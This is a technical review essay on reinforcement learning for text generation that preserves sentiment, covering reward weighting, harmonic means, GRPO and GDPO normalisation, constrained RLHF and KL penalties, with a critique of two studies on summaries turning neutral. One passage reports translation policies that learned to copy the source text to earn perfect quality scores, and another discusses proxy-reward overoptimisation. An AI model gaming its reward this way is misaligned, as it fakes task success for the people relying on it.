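Recent language models still lose some emotion in translation. In *Beyond Semantics*, Wiśniewski and Czudy (2026) had three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters translate English Reddit comments into five European languages and back. They then measured how well classifiers could recognise 22 emotions, such as remorse and curiosity. Average F1 fell by 2.9 to 4.9 points, depending on the model, prompt and classifier. In the worst cases, usually with Polish as the intermediate language, F1 fell by 21.8 points for desire and 17.5 for fear. One comment came back as "Garden RIP" instead of "Sad RIP", because "sad" is the Polish word for an orchard.

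Asking the models to preserve emotion, tone and intensity changed the wording of 28% to 71% of the texts, but it improved F1 by at most about 0.1 points for one model and slightly reduced it for the other two. These figures cover two translations in a row, and the classifiers were trained on the original comments, so some of the loss may come from unfamiliar phrasing. Wiśniewski and Czudy didn't try reinforcement learning.

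Developers who use reinforcement learning for translation now tend to include meaning in the reward. In the *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025), a language model grades each translation for accuracy, fluency, consistency of terminology and style, and cultural fit, and the combined grade is the reward for GRPO. For literary texts, *Better Literary Translation* (2026) adds BLEU to a learned reward as a stable check on wording. Neither reward has a separate term for sentiment.

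A learned score for translation quality can miss a complete failure to translate. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied scoring models that compare a translation with its source, without a human reference. Such a model can give a perfect score to an exact copy of the source, and policies trained on these scores sometimes learned to repeat the input. A multilingual sentiment classifier wouldn't catch this either, since an untranslated sentence keeps its sentiment.

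Liu and colleagues added a score for how well the words of the two texts match, which penalises both omissions and additions. They also gave any output in the wrong language the lowest possible quality score, −25. With these changes, their best model outperformed LLaMAX, a strong open translation model of the same size, across 1,414 language directions.

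## How are several rewards combined and weighted?

A training algorithm needs one number for each text, so anyone who rewards both sentiment and meaning has to combine the two scores. The usual method is a weighted sum, in which the weights set how much of one score offsets a loss in the other. Lei and colleagues gave their polarity reward a weight of 1.0 and their content reward 0.5, so closing the polarity gap by 0.1 offset a loss of 0.2 in content similarity. Their similarity model learned from sentence pairs that people had rated from 0 to 5, and 0.2 corresponds to one point on that scale. The summariser could therefore lose a point of similarity and still raise its total reward, as long as this closed the polarity gap by more than 0.1.

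Suppose a hotel summariser has produced two texts. The reward weights are 1.0 for polarity, w for content and 0.2 for fluency.

| | Polarity gap | Similarity | Fluency | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.13 + 0.40w |
| Text B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.95 | −0.11 + 0.80w |

The totals are equal at w = 0.6, with text A higher below that weight and text B higher above it. At Lei and colleagues' weight of 0.5, A scores 0.33 and B scores 0.29, although A keeps only half as much of the content. A designer could use such pairs to choose the weight. If travellers who have read the reviews prefer B, w should be above 0.6, and further pairs would narrow the range.

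Papers on steering text, including Lei and colleagues', rarely explain their weights this way. In *Positive Text Reframing under Multi-strategy Optimization*, Jia, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained models to rewrite negative sentences with a more positive outlook while keeping their meaning. They weighted sentiment at 1, content at 0.2 and ordinary word prediction at 1, and attributed the choice to "multiple experiments". These weights multiply different kinds of training loss, so the ratio of 1 to 0.2 doesn't show how much content they would trade for a gain in sentiment.

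The main ablation removes each reward entirely, which can show whether a reward helps but not how much weight it needs. With the T5 model, removing the content reward lowered BLEU only from 9.9 to 9.6 but reduced the average gain in positivity from 0.43 to 0.37. With BART, removing the sentiment reward lowered BLEU from 11.4 to 10.8. Each reward therefore also seemed to help with the other's goal. The system generated several candidates and selected one partly for its fluency and similarity to the original, which may have hidden some of the trade-off.

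### Harmonic means

With a weighted sum, a very high score on one reward can make up for a very low score on another. The harmonic mean of two scores a and b, 2ab/(a + b), largely prevents this.

| Sentiment score | Content score | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.485 | 0.039 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.500 | 0.420 |

The arithmetic mean is nearly the same for a text that has lost its content as for a reasonable compromise, while the harmonic mean is more than ten times as high for the compromise. The harmonic mean has an exchange rate too, but it varies with the scores. A small gain in the lower score, b, raises the harmonic mean (a/b)² times as much as an equal gain in the higher score, a. That is about 5 times as much for the compromise and over 2,000 times as much for the text that has lost its content.

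Some balanced texts can't score highest under any weighted sum of rewards. Suppose one text scores 0.9 for sentiment and 0.1 for content, another scores 0.1 and 0.9, and a third scores 0.45 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the third text always gets 0.45, while at least one of the others gets 0.5 or more. The harmonic mean ranks the third text first, at 0.45 against 0.18 for the other two.

*Unpaired Sentiment-to-Sentiment Translation* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that reverses the sentiment of a review sentence. One network deletes the emotional words and a second adds words with the requested sentiment. The first network was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the second network's output. The reward was a harmonic mean of BLEU and a classifier's confidence in the requested sentiment, and the formula weighted BLEU four times as heavily. On Yelp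 reviews, a separate classifier measured the sentiment, and BLEU measured overlap with the original sentence.

| System | Sentiment accuracy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system (CAAE) | 93.22 | 1.17 |
| Pre-training only | 70.61 | 17.02 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 85.71 | 1.08 |
| Both | 80.00 | 22.46 |

The earlier system's output resembles the first text in the previous table. When the task was to make "I would strongly advise against using this company" positive, it produced "I love this place for a great experience here", while the full new system produced "I would love using this company". On a ten-point scale, human raters scored the new system higher than the earlier one for preserving meaning (5.08 against 3.87) but lower for sentiment (6.99 against 7.67).

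The harmonic mean didn't prevent a loss of content when Xu and colleagues skipped the pre-training, which they attribute to two untrained networks being unable to learn much from each other. The reward may have made this worse, because when every sample's BLEU score is near zero, so is every reward, and the policy gets little information about which samples are better. Adding reinforcement learning after pre-training improved both scores over pre-training alone, but the reinforcement learning stage also gave the second network more supervised training. Xu and colleagues didn't compare the harmonic mean with a weighted sum, and Kumari and colleagues compared theirs only with single rewards. The argument for choosing the harmonic mean in these papers therefore depends on its mathematical properties.

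Lei and colleagues' reward is never above zero, so the polarity gap must be converted before it can go into a harmonic mean. Using 1 minus the gap, text A gets 0.56 and text B gets 0.75, so B now ranks higher. Even with no explicit weights, the typical range of each score affects how much it counts. If sentiment scores are usually around 0.9 and sentence-level BLEU around 0.2, a small gain in BLEU raises the harmonic mean about 20 times as much as an equal gain in sentiment.

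### A reward's spread matters as much as its weight

Once the trainer subtracts a baseline, only differences between samples matter. A fluency reward that gives every summary of a hotel 0.9 has no effect, even with a weight of 100. A reward's influence within a group of samples is roughly its weight times its standard deviation in that group.

Suppose GRPO samples four summaries and the weights are 1.0 for polarity and 0.5 for content. The usual approach adds up each summary's weighted rewards, then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The alternative is to normalise each reward within the group before adding them up.

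| Summary | Polarity gap | Similarity | Advantage if summed first | Advantage if normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.50 | −0.45 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 1.34 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.50 | −1.34 | −0.95 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.45 | −0.84 |

Summing the rewards before normalising makes summary 4 more likely and summary 1 less likely, while normalising first does the opposite. The polarity gaps have a standard deviation of only 0.022, compared with 0.1 for content similarity, so when the rewards are summed first, content has more than twice the influence of polarity despite its smaller weight. Normalising first gives both rewards the same spread, so polarity has twice the influence of content, as the weights specify.

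Normalising first also has a problem, because it measures each reward in standard deviations, so the weight of a given polarity gap changes from one input to the next. For these four summaries, reducing the gap by 0.022 counts as much as raising similarity by 0.2. If the gaps had been ten times as large, the reduction would have had to be 0.22 to count as much. If all four gaps are tiny and differ only because of classifier errors, normalisation magnifies those errors until they count as much as real differences.

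A compromise is to measure each reward's spread once and use the same weights for every input. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, with one reward for covering the topics of the source documents and another for hitting a target length. They divided each reward by its standard deviation on about 5% of the training set, doubled the topic reward (a factor chosen on development data), and summed the two before GRPO's normalisation. This keeps the relative weight of the rewards constant across inputs, but the measured spread can become outdated as the policy changes.

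### What GDPO changes

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes normalising each reward separately before adding them up. The method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, then rescales the totals across the whole training batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without this rescaling, some training runs failed to converge.

The main argument for GDPO is that summing rewards before normalising them discards information. Suppose there are two yes-or-no rewards and two outputs. If one output fails both tests and the other passes one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the second output passes both tests, whereas GDPO can give −1.41 and 1.41, so the output that passes both is reinforced more strongly.

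In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, the first two of three outputs pass only the first test, and the third passes only the second. All three have a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. GDPO does the same if the two rewards have equal weights, because the normalised rewards cancel exactly, although Liu and colleagues write that its advantages would not be zero. Exact ties are also less common with continuous scores such as similarity, where GDPO's main effect is to equalise the rewards' spread.

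The experiments compared GDPO and GRPO using the same models, data and rewards. In the first, small Qwen2.5 models learned to call software tools correctly and in the right format. Over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. When Liu and colleagues tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, accuracy was 29.3%, but none of the answers had the right format.

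The second experiment used two rewards, one for solving a maths problem and one for using at most 4,000 tokens. The results on AIME, a difficult maths competition, were as follows.

| Model | Accuracy: untrained / GRPO / GDPO | Answers over the limit: untrained / GRPO / GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 23.1% / 29.4% | 91.5% / 10.8% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 50.2% / 53.1% | 85.6% / 2.1% / 0.2% |
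| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 54.6% / 56.9% | 71.3% / 2.5% / 0.1% |

Both methods made the models much more concise but less accurate than they were before this reinforcement learning, and GDPO reduced accuracy less. Across five maths benchmarks and three models, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in 10, equal in one and lower in four, so the paper's claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms GRPO" is a little too strong.

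Other projects have adopted GDPO, including *APE* (2026) for rewriting image prompts and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) for answering questions with a search engine. It's less clear how well GDPO suits sentiment, because Liu and colleagues' rewards came from fixed rules, such as whether an answer matched the correct one, and a polarity classifier is much noisier.

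### When one reward is easier to earn

Liu and colleagues also ran a weight sweep, which the sentiment papers lack. They kept the weight for correct answers at 1 and trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with length weights of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Reducing the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always upwards. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it.

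They attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the two rewards. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose training curves they describe in detail, both methods reached the maximum length score within about 100 of the 500 steps, while correctness initially fell. For GDPO, normalisation may also contribute. Suppose half of 16 sampled answers are correct and only one, a correct answer, is too long. That answer's normalised scores are +1 for correctness and −3.9 for length. Its total is −2.9 with a length weight of 1 and −0.9 with a weight of 0.5, and it reaches zero only when the weight falls to about 0.25.

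Changing the length reward so that only correct answers could earn it worked better than changing its weight. With GDPO, the 7B model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and the share of overlong answers from 2.1% to 29.2%. Under the revised reward, lowering the weight steadily increased the number of long answers, as expected.

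A travel site could similarly give credit for matching the reviews' polarity only if similarity is at least 0.6. The polarity reward would then have to be 1 minus the gap. In Lei and colleagues' version, the highest possible reward is 0, so giving 0 to texts below the threshold would give the top reward to texts that lost the content. With 1 minus the gap, text A gets 0 and text B gets 0.7.

### Weights that change with each text

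Weights can also depend on which property a text lacks. de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024), in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, trained Llama 2 7B with PPO to continue short prompts in two styles at once, such as negative and informal. A classifier scored each style, and they based the style's weight on the gradient of the classifier's loss, which is larger the further the text is from the desired style. For a two-way classifier, the weight is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the text has the style. If a text scores 0.95 for negativity and 0.20 for informality, informality gets 94% of the weight.

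They compared this with four rewards that weighted both styles equally. The first used the classifier's probability, the second used a calibrated score meant to reflect the classifier's confidence more accurately, the third used the classifier's raw score before conversion to a probability (the logit), and the fourth used +1 if the style was present and −1 if it wasn't.

| Reward | Texts with both styles | Perplexity | Repeated word pairs |
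|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 38.5% | 76.6 | 0.28 |
| Calibrated score | 19.0% | 73.5 | 0.30 |
| Logit | 52.7% | 98.9 | 0.16 |
| +1 or −1 | 56.8% | 32.3 | 0.28 |
| Dynamic weights | 60.3% | 31.5 | 0.17 |

Before training, the figure for both styles was 34.1%. Dynamic weighting did best, but the +1 or −1 reward came close, so much of the improvement over probabilities doesn't require changing the weights. For negative and formal text, the +1 or −1 reward was about ten points better on formality, while dynamic weighting was about eight points better on negativity. Annotators preferred dynamic weighting for both style and naturalness, but they compared it only with the logit version.

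This comparison of reward formulas was fairly well controlled, since the base model, classifiers and prompts were the same throughout. However, the classifiers that supplied the rewards also measured the results, and the alternatives used equal weights that weren't tuned for the task. Well-chosen fixed weights might have done as well.

The paper's equations also leave the reward calculation unclear. In the main formula, the reward for a style that is present is its weight times 1 − p, where p is the classifier's score for that style. A text scoring 0.6 on both styles would then get 0.4, and one scoring 0.95 on both would get 0.05. A later formula multiplies the weight by p instead, which would give the second text the higher reward.

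Dynamic weighting helped less with combinations that are rare in human writing. The share of texts that were both positive and formal rose from 35% to 70%, while the share that were both negative and formal rose from 7% to only 38%. Adding a third style worked in some cases, but when the target was toxic, negative and informal text, only 19% of outputs were toxic. The rewards contained no term for content, and de Langis and colleagues found that training for style changed the factual claims in continuations of Wikipedia sentences.

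### Minimum standards instead of weights

The owners of the travel site may find it easier to say "similarity must be at least 0.7" than to decide how much similarity a smaller gap is worth. One way to enforce such a standard is to check every text. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that is the minimum of three yes-or-no scores, for format, length and diversity, so a response earns 1 if it passes all three tests and 0 otherwise. Passing one test can't make up for failing another, but a response that narrowly fails one test gets the same score as one that fails all three. If every sample in a GRPO group fails, the policy learns nothing from the reward.

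The other way is to set the standard for the policy's average and let training adjust the weight. In the hotel example, the policy would maximise

E[polarity reward] + μ · (E[similarity] − 0.7)

where μ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the current weight on similarity. After each step, the trainer increases μ if average similarity is below 0.7 and reduces it if the average is above 0.7. Suppose μ starts at 0.5 and changes by the size of the shortfall. An average similarity of 0.6 raises it to 0.6, and an average of 0.75 at the next step lowers it to 0.55. The policy still trains on a weighted sum, but the exchange rate moves until the policy meets the standard. Individual texts may not meet it, however, since a policy that scores 0.9 half the time and 0.5 the other half also averages 0.7.

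Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used multipliers to keep rewards from going too high as well as too low. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of a conversation. One reward measured the generated line's word and synonym overlap with the real next line, and the other measured whether both lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. The gold reward was a separate score that averaged other measures of wording and diversity.

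They first trained policies on each reward alone, without a KL penalty, to find what they call its proxy point, the value beyond which the gold reward began to fall. Because the two rewards were correlated, they also fitted a surface to the gold reward as a function of both. The best combination on this surface differed from the two separate proxy points, and using it as the target gave better results.

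The most successful version required the policy to hit both targets while staying as close as possible to the original GPT-2. Its multipliers could become negative, so if a reward rose above its target, training pushed it back down. A second version, which only required the rewards to be at least as high as their targets, did almost as well, but its intent score kept rising past the target.

Both versions ended with a higher gold reward than ordinary PPO with fixed weights. To make the comparison fair, Moskovitz and colleagues chose the fixed weights from ten trial runs, the same number they had used to find the targets. They repeated the main experiments with five random seeds. When they trained three times as long, the constrained policy was also more stable. But a third constrained version, which maximised the rewards but capped them at their targets, did worse than the other two, probably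 because its training was unstable.

The method requires choosing targets instead of weights. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results, and finding the right targets required repeated access to the gold reward. A variant that searched for the targets within a single run used less computation, but its starting guesses may already have been good because the range of workable targets was small. The gold reward was a set of automatic metrics, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer the constrained policy's replies.

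Another weakness is that the standard theory guarantees convergence only for the average of the policies over training, but developers normally use the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes an algorithm meant to make the last policy converge when training maximises one reward while keeping others above set minimums.

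A single multiplier may also suit some inputs better than others. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes methods that learn a separate penalty for exceeding each budget an agent might get, based on how often the agent exceeds it. By analogy, a summariser could have one content multiplier for mixed reviews and another for nearly unanimous ones, because matching a mixed set in a few sentences may make the content harder to preserve.

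### Plotting the trade-off

When each method is trained with only one set of weights, it is hard to tell whether one method is better or whether the weights just favour different rewards. If one summariser has a smaller polarity gap and another preserves more content, the second might have matched the first's gap with a lower content weight. A fair comparison requires training each method with several sets of weights and plotting the polarity gap against the content score. One method is clearly better if its gap is smaller at every content score.

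*Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019) gets a similar curve from a single training run. At each saved checkpoint, it records the task reward and the model's perplexity on human-written test dialogues, which rises as the model moves away from human language. It then plots the highest reward reached within each perplexity limit. For the hotel summariser, the equivalent would be the smallest polarity gap among checkpoints with a similarity of at least 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and so on. This takes much less compute than a weight sweep, but it shows only the trade-offs the policy reached during training with one set of weights.

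A weight sweep can also miss compromises, because a balanced text may score lower than some other text whatever the weights. Setting a minimum similarity of 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7 instead would let the designer search directly for the smallest gap at each level. Lei and colleagues' ablation gives two points on such a trade-off curve for opinion summaries, at content weights of 0 and 0.5. It did not test a weight between them, which might have kept more of the improvement in polarity for a small loss of content.

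## Does keeping the model close to its starting point protect or flatten sentiment?

The KL penalty's coefficient β controls the trade-off between the whole reward and staying close to the reference model, whereas the weights discussed so far trade one reward against another. In theory, a larger β protects the reference model's sentiment by limiting how far the reward can shift it. But two 2026 studies of summarisation report the opposite, with summaries becoming more neutral as β increased. Their figures are too inconsistent to overturn the theory, but an earlier study found a similar anomaly, and nobody has explained either result.

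### Deriving the best policy

The formula for the best policy, stated earlier without proof, follows from a short derivation, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also gives. For a given input, the policy π maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty:

J(π) = E[R(y)] − β · E[log π(y) − log πref(y)]

Taking −β outside the average gives

J(π) = −β · E[log π(y) − log πref(y) − R(y)/β]

Now multiply the reference model's probability for each text by exp(R(y)/β), and divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

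π*(y) = πref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Since log π*(y) = log πref(y) + R(y)/β − log Z, the objective becomes

J(π) = −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β · log Z

The policy does not affect the last term. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

Suppose the reference model writes emotional text 40% of the time, and the reward is 0.1 higher for neutral text. The best policy changes the odds of emotional text from 2/3 to (2/3)exp(−0.1/β).

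| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of emotional text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 29% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 38% |

As β grows, the share of emotional text returns towards the reference model's 40%. If the reward favoured emotional text by 0.1 instead, the shares at the first three values of β would be 83%, 64% and 52%. Increasing β would then make the text less emotional, but never less emotional than the reference model's.

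Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(R(y)/β) is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. The smaller β is, the more strongly the reward counts as evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring texts, even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues therefore credit the penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the loss of variety to reward maximisation, which the KL term only opposes.

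The protection is weak when β is small. At β = 0.01, the share of emotional text in the example would be 0.003%. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that under commonly used settings, including a small β, the optimal policy tends to have little variety. Preserving variety also doesn't guarantee better text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding that, at a given distance from the reference model, KL penalties increased the proxy reward but not the gold reward.

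In Korbak and colleagues' interpretation, training can go wrong either because the reward defines a bad target distribution or because the model fails to reach the target. Both possibilities matter for the results that seem to contradict the derivation.

### The summaries that became more neutral

Krasitskii and colleagues reported this kind of sentiment drift in a June 2026 study and again that August in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*. In both, they trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to summarise Reddit posts and CNN/DailyMail news articles, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with PPO, using a learned reward and a β of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. They kept only source texts with a clear sentiment and tested the models in English, Arabic, Finnish, French, German, Hungarian, Italian and Spanish. In the June study, they used machine translation to produce the data.

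Their main measure is sentiment variance, which shows how widely a classifier's sentiment scores are spread. They also used Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the sentiment distributions of sources and summaries, with lower values meaning a closer match, and ROUGE-L to measure word overlap. The August study gives these results:

| Training | β | ROUGE-L | Sentiment variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | – | 35.8 | 0.210 |
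| PPO | 0.05 | 36.2 | 0.184 |
| PPO | 0.1 | 36.8 | 0.121 |
| PPO | 0.2 | 37.1 | 0.073 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 36.1 | 0.168 |
| DPO | 0.2 | 36.4 | 0.152 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 36.7 | 0.141 |

PPO removed 12% of the variance at the smallest KL penalty weight (β) and 65% at the largest. Krasitskii and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty is the main cause of the drift. They suggest the penalty discourages rare words, and that emotional words are often rare.

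But a larger β should bring both measures closer to those of the supervised model, which is the reference model here. Instead, both moved further away, with ROUGE-L going from 35.8 to 37.1. This suggests that the policy with the strongest penalty ended up furthest from the reference model. The August study doesn't report the KL of any policy, so readers can't check this.

DPO shows the same ordering, and its β comes from the same formula for the best policy. Krasitskii and colleagues say that DPO flattens sentiment less than PPO, but that depends on which runs are compared, since PPO at β = 0.05 kept more variance than any DPO run.

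Three annotators also compared 50 pairs of summaries. Their average rating was 3.4 for the supervised model and 2.1 for the model trained with PPO, with lower ratings apparently meaning more neutral text. This supports the finding that the summaries became more neutral, but doesn't show that the KL penalty caused the change.

### The attribution to the KL penalty

To find the cause, Krasitskii and colleagues split the training gradient into components from the reward, the KL penalty and PPO's clipping. They then used integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path, in this case in 50 steps from the supervised model's parameters to the trained policy's. They did this for the 10% of tokens most relevant to sentiment, and interpreted a component's negative score as a sign that it had suppressed the token.

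This interpretation conflicts with how the penalty works. Because the penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model, it discourages emotional text only if the policy writes it more often than the reference model does. In the example, the policy writes emotional text 15% of the time and the reference model 40%, so the penalty pushes the policy's share up.

Negative scores could still result from which tokens the researchers examined. KL is an average over the policy's own text and is never negative, so that text is, on average, at least as likely under the policy as under the reference model. The penalty therefore pushes it down on average, whatever its sentiment. In the June study, the KL component's score was −0.31 for positive tokens and −0.34 for negative ones, but also −0.12 for neutral ones. The scores for positive and negative tokens may be further below zero because the emotional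 words still in the summaries were ones the policy had made more likely.

The published formula also has a problem. The August study defines the KL loss as the log-ratio of a summary's probabilities under the policy and the reference model. This log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so its derivative with respect to any one token's log-probability is always 1. If the code followed the formula, the KL component's score would be the same for an emotional word as for "the".

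The two studies also disagree about the size of the effect. The June study attributes 62% of the suppression of emotional tokens to KL, 28% to the reward and 10% to clipping. The August study says that KL accounts for about 82% of negative attribution, but its table shows something else:

| Component | Positive share | Negative share |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| KL penalty | 0.18 | 0.82 |
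| Clipping | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Each row adds up to 1, so 82% of KL's own attribution was negative. We would also need the total size of each component's attribution to calculate KL's share of all the suppression. If the three totals were equal, KL's share would be 38%.

### Other inconsistencies in the two studies

In the June study, sentiment variance is the spread of scores within a text, while in the August study it is the spread across the dataset. Neither directly measures neutrality. If every summary scored 0.9, the variance across the dataset would be zero even though all of them were strongly positive.

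Despite the different definitions, both papers report 0.210 for the supervised model and 0.121 for PPO. The June paper also gives PPO variances of 0.58, 0.51 and 0.44 for the three values of β, several times its figure of 0.121. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, so these numbers must come from a different scale or measure.

The results by language also conflict. Both papers say that languages with complex word forms, such as Finnish and Hungarian, lose the most sentiment. The June figures support this, with variance 36% lower in summaries than in their sources for Finnish, 38% lower for Hungarian and 25% lower for English. However, these drops include any sentiment already lost in supervised training. In the August table, Finnish and Hungarian have higher variances after PPO (0.163 and 0.175) than English (0.121), which would mean less neutral summaries, but the table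 doesn't give the variances before PPO.

### Relaxing the penalty on emotional words

Krasitskii and colleagues also tried a sentiment-aware KL penalty, which multiplies the penalty on each sentiment-bearing token by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.3, these tokens get 70% of the usual penalty.

| Penalty | Sentiment variance | Jensen-Shannon divergence | ROUGE-L | Stated drift reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
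| Supervised model | 0.210 | 0.082 | 35.8 | – |
| Standard | 0.121 | 0.145 | 36.8 | – |
| Relaxed, γ = 0.3 | 0.158 | 0.112 | 36.5 | 18.2% |
| Relaxed, γ = 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.105 | 36.3 | 21.7% |

The stated reductions don't follow from the other columns. Standard PPO reduced variance by 0.089. The relaxed penalty recovered 0.037 of that, or 42%, with γ = 0.3, and 52% with γ = 0.5. Dividing the recovered amounts by the supervised model's variance gives 17.6% and 21.9%, close to the stated figures but not equal to them. The annotators' average rating rose from 2.1 to 2.9, so readers apparently noticed the change.

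A relaxed penalty can add emotion whether or not the standard penalty caused the drift, so the improvement does not confirm that it did. The relaxed penalty is no longer smallest when the policy equals the reference model, because it penalises differences on emotional text less. In the example, with γ = 0.3 and no reward, the relaxed objective raises the share of emotional text from 40% to 49%. With the reward for neutral text restored and β = 0.1, the share is 22%, compared with 20% under the standard penalty.

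The result also depends on how the code implements the penalty. Many implementations subtract it from the reward as a fixed number and don't differentiate it separately. This makes no difference on average with a standard penalty, but it matters when the weights vary between tokens. In the example, training would then settle at 16%, below the standard penalty's 20%. This is because the penalty becomes a bonus for texts the policy writes less often than the reference model does, and relaxing the penalty shrinks that bonus for emotional text.

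### Could the theory and the results both be right?

Training may have stopped before the policy reached the optimum. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* argues that trainers usually optimise policies only a little, so the formula may not describe the result. But this doesn't explain the order of the PPO results. In the two-outcome example, if training follows the exact gradient, a policy with a larger β is closer to the reference model after any given amount of training. For DPO, the gradient at the start is proportional to β, so a short run with a larger β could move the policy further from the reference model. However, the June study used AdamW, which largely cancels such differences in scale.

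Unstable training at low β fits the PPO results better. *SuperHF* (2023) reports that the average reward in its reinforcement learning runs rose from −2.86 with no KL penalty to −1.85 at β = 0.2, then fell to −2.13 at β = 0.4. The best policy's reward cannot rise as β grows, so the paper attributes the initial rise to unstable training at low β. If Krasitskii and colleagues' reward favoured neutral summaries, a more stable run at β = 0.2 might have learned that preference more fully.

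This can't explain a similar result from Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts with PPO, and summaries of the same post became less varied as they raised β from 0.01 to 1.0. They had expected the summaries to become more varied, as they were before reinforcement learning, and they offer no explanation for the result. The summaries also became generally worse according to GPT-4, so the runs with a small β had not failed to learn. The theory does hold in some experiments. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) tried coefficients from 0 to 500 with a reward based on prediction error, and larger ones kept the model closer to its initial distribution.

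Another possibility is an error in how the code applies the penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that placing the log-ratio directly in the loss gives a gradient that averages zero, so it adds noise without pulling the policy back. In the paper's experiments with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, this version made training unstable at several values of β. The August study writes its KL loss in this form, although PPO code usually subtracts the penalty from the reward, which Shah and colleagues show gives the correct gradient. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) reports that clipping the log-ratio also changes the objective.

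Even the stated β may be wrong. Krasitskii and colleagues trained their models with the TRL library. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that older versions of TRL could adjust β to reach a target KL, as Ziegler and colleagues did. If this feature was active, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 were only starting values. That would make the policies more alike but wouldn't obviously reverse their order.

A different reference model could reverse the order. Suppose the penalty pulled the policy towards a model that writes emotional text 10% of the time, and emotional text earned 0.1 more reward than other text. The best policy would then write emotional text 45% of the time at β = 0.05, 23% at 0.1 and 15% at 0.2. This matches the order of the PPO results, but the August study's stated reference model is the supervised one, which had the highest variance.

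The reward could also produce the pattern without any mistake. The example assumed that all emotional texts get the same reward. Suppose instead that the reference model writes neutral text 60% of the time (reward 0.2), ordinary emotional text 39% of the time (reward 0) and outstanding emotional text 1% of the time (reward 0.6). The emotional share under the best policy is then 98% at β = 0.05, 50% at 0.1 and 27% at 0.2. It rises to 31% at 0.4 and, as β grows further, returns to the reference model's 40%. So the derivation guarantees a return to the reference model only when β is large enough, and three values of β may not cover the turning point.

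A few more runs would help narrow down these explanations. The simplest would set the reward to zero. Because the policy starts out identical to the reference model, a correctly implemented penalty should cause no systematic drift, so any such drift would suggest a bug in the code. A run with a very large β should give a variance close to 0.210. Reporting the measured KL and average reward for every run would also help, since both should fall as β rises if training reaches the optimum.

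Researchers could estimate the best policy's sentiment without training it by sampling many summaries of each post from the supervised model, weighting each one by exp(R/β) and calculating the weighted variance of sentiment. If the variance fell as β rose from 0.05 to 0.2, the reward would explain the result, but if it rose, the training would be at fault. The estimate would be unreliable at very small β because a few high-scoring summaries would get nearly all the weight.

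### Other evidence that training flattens emotion

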